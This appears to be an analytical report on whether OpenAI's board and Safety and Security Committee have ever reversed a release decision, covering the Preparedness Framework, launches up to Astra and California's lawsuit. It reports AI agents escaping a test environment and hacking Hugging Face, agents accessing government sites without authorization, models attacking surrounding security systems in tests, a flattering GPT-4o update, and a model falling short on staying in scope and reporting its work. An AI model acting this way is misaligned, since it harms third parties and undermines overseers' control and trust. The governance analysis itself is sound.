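Directors with these powers still need someone to tell them when to use them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

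In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overall view of the dangers. On OpenAI's account, Jain would have that view, so a director who wanted it could ask her.

Breaking up the Preparedness team would have mattered more under the 2023 framework, which made the team responsible for the monthly report to the Board. Appendix B of the current framework gives the team no duties, so OpenAI could dissolve it without breaching the decision-making rules. The directors would lose an informal source of advice, but no document they are entitled to.

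The SSC may not have staff of its own to make up for this. When the agreements came out, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told the Associated Press he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people. Ten months later, he and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable help from the company's employees, free of charge. Those employees could provide the expertise the SSC lacks, but they would still work for the company it oversees.

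Taylor's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman added to the critics' concern. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is an odd description from the chair of the board that holds the reversal right, but the question was about research, so his answer does not show that he thinks the Foundation has no oversight role.

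### Paul Christiano joins the Board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later tested advanced models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so, like Kolter, he can vote on a reversal only because the right belongs to the Foundation's board.

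Christiano's appointment makes it more likely that a director will question the company's technical judgment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and called these figures subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that developers could improve their safeguards, "including slowing development as necessary". He would probably be willing to consider halting a release, though he has only one vote on each body.

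The appointment may also meet a deadline. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, and Christiano and Kolter make two. California's slightly different wording calls for at least one "current" director besides Kolter. Read strictly, that means someone already on the Board in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano, but California's attorney general may well accept a new director who serves the same purpose.

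### What "may be reviewed" implies

OpenAI described the chain again in its 18 November 2026 post on managing frontier AI risk, writing that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC of the Foundation's board. In Appendix B, "may" permits the Board to reverse a decision, but in the post it seems to mean only that a review is possible. OpenAI does not specify there who decides whether one takes place.

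Taken literally, this is weaker than the 2025 framework, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every covered deployment and provides for SSC visibility into processes. It also fits poorly with an approval right, because the committee can hardly approve a decision it hasn't been shown.

A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI used "may" because only some safety decisions reach the SSC. The post covers a model's whole life, from early research to public release, and a company makes many small safety decisions in that time that no board committee needs to see. This reading is more likely because a blog post does not amend the framework or the agreements with the attorneys general. But the post does not specify which decisions the SSC sees, and OpenAI could easily have written "must" for models rated High or Critical.

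### The unfinished rewrite

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 was already late by one of the company's own standards. OpenAI had said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should have set out beforehand.

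*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says the company is "working on a framework" to codify its practices for documenting risks during training. That framework could be part of the rewrite or a separate document. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and a brief news search on 4 December 2026 found none. The latest known wording of the reversal right is still the sentence in Appendix B, which was more than 19 months old by then.

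A new version of the framework could easily name the Foundation's board, include the SSC's power to halt releases, and explain how the company must carry out a reversal. OpenAI could also delete the reversal sentence, arguing that the SSC's power has made it unnecessary. California's right to advance notice might not apply, because it covers changes to the committee's authority and the sentence concerns the full Board. Delaware's right to notice might apply, since OpenAI must notify the state's attorney general of "significant changes in corporate governance", but OpenAI could argue that deleting one sentence from a company policy is not significant.

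## Whether the board has ever reversed a decision

There is no public record of the Board reversing a decision under either framework. OpenAI has no duty to publish a reversal, so the lack of a record does not prove that none occurred. OpenAI has also delayed, paused or withdrawn several models, and without a clear test it would be easy to credit the Board with decisions that management made.

### What would count as a reversal

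A reversal occurs when the Board or its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) acts against a decision by Leadership, such as a launch approval, and thereby changes the outcome. If a chief executive postpones a launch because his own staff are worried, that is not a reversal, because no director has overruled him. Nor is it a reversal if the SSC hears a briefing and raises no objection, because the decision stands.

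Counting an SSC order to halt a release as a board reversal stretches the term slightly. The framework's sentence on reversals still names the Board, so the committee would strictly be using its own power. But it makes sense to include such orders, because directors would still have overruled Leadership, and the SSC is the committee most likely to do that.

Looking only for reversals misses cases where the board influences a decision before it is made. If Kolter warned Altman that the SSC would halt a release, and Altman dropped the plan before approving it, there would be no decision to reverse. Such warnings may well be more common than reversals, and they are even harder for outsiders to see.

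### What silence can show

Kolter is the only director known to have been asked about this directly. In the November 2025 interview published by The Independent, he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the SSC had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. His refusal doesn't suggest either answer, because a chair who keeps proceedings confidential has to refuse in both cases. If he said "no" whenever that was true, a refusal would reveal that the answer was "yes". The question was also broader than reversal, since the SSC could have mitigated a release by asking for an extra safeguard before Leadership decided anything.

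He did say that the SSC can request delays. If management agrees to a request, it can announce the delay as its own decision, and the public will see the company being cautious without learning that the committee asked for the delay.

How much silence proves depends on how visible a reversal would have been. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the Board has reversed at least one decision. Let *d* be the chance that the public would have heard about it. After hearing nothing, the chance should fall to:

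0.2 × (1 − *d*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8]

If the Board had pulled a popular model from the market, millions of users would have noticed, so *d* might be 95%, and the chance that this happened falls to about 1%. If the Board had quietly held back a model that nobody outside OpenAI was expecting, *d* might be 10%, and the chance falls only to 18%. Silence is therefore good evidence that the Board has not withdrawn a major model after launch, but very poor evidence about what it did before launches.

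OpenAI employees have repeatedly told reporters about rushed tests, which makes the lack of reports of a reversal slightly stronger evidence that none has happened. But many people at the company know how long testers were given, while very few might know about a private request from Kolter to Altman.

### The cases by date

| Date | Decision | Who announced it | Board role disclosed | Did the outcome change? |
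|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Release GPT-4o | OpenAI | None known | No |
| September 2024 | Release o1 | OpenAI | Review by the SSC | No |
| April 2025 | Release GPT-4.1 without a system card | OpenAI | None known | No |
| April 2025 | Withdraw an update to GPT-4o | Altman | None known | Yes, after launch |
| July 2025 | Delay OpenAI's open-weight models | Altman | None known | Yes, by a few weeks |
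| July 2025 | Release ChatGPT agent, treated as High in biology | OpenAI | None known | No |
| August 2026 | Pause part of the work on Astra | OpenAI | None known | Yes, for some training |
| September 2026 | Release Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI | None in *Path to Astra* | No |
| September 2026 | Pause training of the most advanced models | OpenAI | None known | Yes |
| September 2026 | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None known | Yes |

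Management made every known change of course, and each was toward more caution. None of these cases counts as a board reversal, because directors are not known to have acted against a Leadership decision in any of them.

### GPT-4o and o1

GPT-4o was the first major model OpenAI launched under the 2023 framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Some employees complained that the company had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

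The SSC could not have intervened because the Board did not create it until May 28, after OpenAI had announced a new model earlier that month (Carrier Management, 2024). Only the full Board could have reversed the launch. If testing really took a week, the results existed for only a few days before the launch, and a monthly report would have reached the directors in time only if it happened to be due in those few days.

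The directors may also have had no grounds to act. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o Medium overall, and the 2023 framework allowed it to release models with that rating. A director could still have objected that a week of testing was too short to justify the rating, and asked for more. That would have been a good use of the board's power to mandate a different course, but there is no sign that any director tried it.

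The o1 release in September 2024 is the clearest case in which OpenAI disclosed that directors played a role. In its update that month, OpenAI said that the SSC had reviewed the model's safety assessment, which shows that test results for at least one important model reached directors outside management. OpenAI did not describe what the committee asked, whether it wanted any changes, or how long it had to read the assessment. The launch went ahead, so the review did not lead to a reversal.

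OpenAI was willing to publicize the Safety and Security Committee's involvement with o1. It was announcing the committee's new powers at the time, and o1 was a convenient example of the committee at work. OpenAI did not make similar statements about most later models, which is slight evidence that the committee did less on them, but OpenAI may simply have had less reason to mention the committee.

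### Shorter tests and the first High models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient. A few days later it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes.

The 2023 framework was still in force when GPT-4.1 came out, because OpenAI published its replacement the next day. The board should therefore still have received the monthly report, which would have let it question the shorter tests. The decision not to publish a system card also stood, so this case offers no evidence that the board objected.

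OpenAI did reverse a decision the same month. It had updated GPT-4o in a way that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it withdrew the update within days after complaints. Altman announced the withdrawal. OpenAI later admitted that some of its testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off, and that it had been wrong to launch anyway. Management corrected its own mistake, so this was not a reversal by the board, but it shows how public a withdrawal is.

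In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its open-weight models to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The company published them in early August. Because nobody can recall published weights, a conscientious committee would want to act before this kind of release. The SSC may have asked for the delay, but Altman presented it as the company's decision, and he would also have made the announcement if he had acted alone.

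Later that month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for a user on its own virtual computer. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High for biological and chemical risks, a precaution it took without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The release mattered for the Board because it was the first time someone had to judge whether safeguards were good enough to release a model in the High category. Leadership judged that they were.

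### Astra and the duty to halt

The Board's strongest basis for intervening is the 2025 framework's requirement that OpenAI halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If the Board was ever going to overrule Leadership, the first Critical model was a likely time to do it.

OpenAI first warned in August 2026 that it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organizations to test the model before release.

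OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that after the Hugging Face break-in it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September.

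It is debatable whether this satisfied the duty to halt. In OpenAI's favour, the duty applies when a model reaches Critical, and for most of August the company had only a preliminary finding. OpenAI said new security requirements were in place by the time it made the designation. If those requirements met a Critical standard, OpenAI could continue under its own rules.

The framework does not define a Critical standard. Its appendix describes safeguards and security controls for High models, and OpenAI had not published the update it expected to make before any model reached Critical. Somebody had to decide during those weeks what the standard was and whether the company had met it. The framework also calls for additional safeguards as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. A strict director could have argued that all training of Astra should stop until the Board had seen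 the new standard in writing, while a more relaxed one could have accepted the partial pause as a sensible precaution.

*Path to Astra* does not mention the Board, the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but this is only weak evidence that they were not involved. The framework requires the SAG to review every covered deployment, so it very probably reviewed Astra, and the SSC could also have done so without being mentioned. Still, OpenAI was trying to reassure the public about its most dangerous model to date, and a statement that an independent committee had examined the safeguards would have helped.

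The directors may have looked at the evidence and agreed with Leadership. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

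A skeptical director could reply that OpenAI designed these tests, and that an 8.5% failure rate is high for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Classifiers and monitoring should catch some of what the model fails to refuse, but *Path to Astra* does not give a figure for the combined safeguards. Requiring that figure before release would have been reasonable.

Astra's release was not a reversal by the test above, because leadership decided to release the model and the release went ahead. The August pauses did change OpenAI's actions, but the company attributed them to its response to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's abilities. The directors might have demanded the pauses, encouraged them or learned of them afterwards.

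Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who might have pressed hardest, joined the board too late to vote on the launch. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment on 9 September, six days after the rollout began. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation described the SSC's role as governance over safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI" but did not mention a review of Astra.

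### The model that OpenAI held back

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra most resembles what outsiders would see if the board successfully intervened. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release the model for the time being. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up too easily.

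OpenAI delayed a release until it could fix a safety problem, which closely fits Kolter's description of the power of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The problem also falls within the committee's remit, which is wider than the catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier.

However, the available explanation suggests that management made the decision. Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and Jain, a member of staff, explained the decision. Nobody has reported that Leadership had already approved the launch. If it had not, OpenAI simply decided against releasing a model that failed its tests, which is how the framework should normally work.

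Management also had its own reasons to be cautious. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By then, Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. The Board did not need to overrule him to slow OpenAI down, so the autumn of 2026 is a poor test of whether it would.

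### When the directors learned of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The public record does not give a date on which anyone told the Board or the SSC.

OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. If that is correct, management could not have told the directors about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so the directors might have heard only shortly before the public did.

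California also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. A reporting rule could have brought these signs to a director only if staff noticed them. In that case, staff had information that the SSC would have wanted, and the committee could have asked for the tests to stop.

The decision worth reversing was an earlier one that California alleges OpenAI made, to omit or remove safeguards from experimental models while training and testing them. There can be good reasons for this, because testers need to know what a model can do without safeguards. But it makes the security of the test environment very important, and a director who knew about the practice could have asked for proof of that security. It is not public whether any director knew.

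### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026. In the opening of the complaint, the state refers to both as "OpenAI" and does not separate the directors' actions from management's. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", but in that passage it does not accuse the Board or the SSC by name.

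Bonta blamed the attack on an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" and rapid development over safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he proved this, it would reflect badly on the directors, whose job includes putting safety before growth. But a poor culture could be the SSC's failure, for not objecting, or management's, for keeping information from it.

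IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims by the state, one for unfair competition and one for public nuisance. Neither is a claim for breach of the October 2025 agreement that protects the SSC's power to halt releases. If the company had defied an order from the committee and California knew about it, the state would probably have said so prominently. This is modest evidence that the state knows of no such defiance, but it isn't evidence about whether the committee issued orders that the company obeyed.

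According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI appears to have identified some of them only after July, so the total does not establish that the SSC knew about 80 incidents and failed to act. Judging the committee's response would require knowing how many incidents OpenAI had recorded before July and whether any appeared in a report to the committee.

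California says it cannot get full answers to its subpoenas of OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state describing the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If an attorney general with subpoena powers has received so little, it is unsurprising that the public has not seen the SSC's minutes.

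OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He cited its technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. His reply did not address the directors' role. No court has ruled on the allegations.

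### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI put several current and former directors under oath, but the best-known testimony gives little evidence of whether the Board has ever reversed a safety decision. Sutskever's deposition from October 2025 concerned the events that led to Altman's dismissal, which happened before OpenAI published the framework. Taylor's remark about which part of OpenAI ensures safety came after the framework, but it did not concern the review of a release.

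The case was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a nonprofit, so lawyers had little reason to question a director about the approval of a particular model. The lack of a reversal in the testimony is therefore weak evidence that the board never reversed a decision, especially for releases nobody asked about.

### Why the record might be empty

The simplest explanation is that the Board never had an occasion to reverse a decision. That would mean models stayed within the framework's limits, recommendations favoured release, and the chief executive followed them, which describes the first 16 months fairly well. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the new framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If so, the directors had little reason to stop a launch under a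 framework about catastrophic harm. But the assessment depended on OpenAI's own tests, and employees had complained that some of those were rushed.

This explanation is weaker from July 2025, when OpenAI began releasing products that it treated as High. Someone had to accept the remaining risk of each release. A board that examines many close decisions would probably disagree with management occasionally, if only to ask for two more weeks of tests, though the directors may have agreed every time, including on Astra.

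The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have disagreed with management, which then gave way before there was a decision to reverse. If so, we would expect delays that management announced as its own, fewer problems after briefings, and committee papers full of questions and requests. There were delays in July 2025 and again in 2026, but any such papers are confidential. Management acting alone would have produced the same delays, so we cannot tell from the public evidence whether they came from the committee's persuasion or the chief executive's own caution. A dated request from the SSC, sent before management changed its plans, would distinguish between these explanations.

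A formal reversal could also have been kept secret. If so, we would expect unexplained launch delays and, eventually, a leak, a departing director's account or a court document. OpenAI has been reticent about its governance. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), a CalMatters story republished by KPBS, reported that the company had not responded when asked what would preserve the Foundation's independence. OpenAI has since become more open about how its models behave. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that in September 2026 the company adopted a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". That framework covers model behaviour, so a board decision to stop a release would fall outside it.

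The least flattering explanation is that the directors have not looked closely enough or have not dared to object. If so, one would expect launches to continue despite staff complaints, directors to learn of serious problems late, and delays to happen only when management wanted them. Parts of the record fit this explanation. OpenAI launched GPT-4o after a week of tests, and every known delay came from management. Nathan Calvin of Encode told the Associated Press in 2025 that some of the commitments could "just be the words on paper", though he added that nobody knew yet.

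These facts do not prove that the SSC is weak. It did not exist when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and OpenAI says it did not know about the Hugging Face attack until Hugging Face reported it, so the directors may have been unaware because monitoring below them failed. The public record up to mid-2026 would look almost the same whether the committee was weak or was effective but discreet.

Different explanations may also hold at different times. The board most likely had no occasion to reverse a decision up to the spring of 2025, when the models were less dangerous by OpenAI's own measure. That explanation is much less convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the framework required a judgement that directors had good reason to examine. In that case, it remains plausible that they quietly agreed with the decision, influenced it early or oversaw it weakly. A secret reversal is possible for the pauses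 or for Astra, but there is no direct evidence of one.

New evidence could come from outside reviews or from California's lawsuit. ITPro reports that OpenAI gave four outside organizations deep access to its models, staff and internal documents in November 2026, and that they plan to publish their findings. They are examining model behaviour and the quality of safeguards, so they may reveal a warning that directors should have received without showing whether they received it. The lawsuit is more promising because, if it continues, the state could demand the SSC's minutes and its messages to Leadership, which would show whether the committee asked for the August pause or read about it afterwards.
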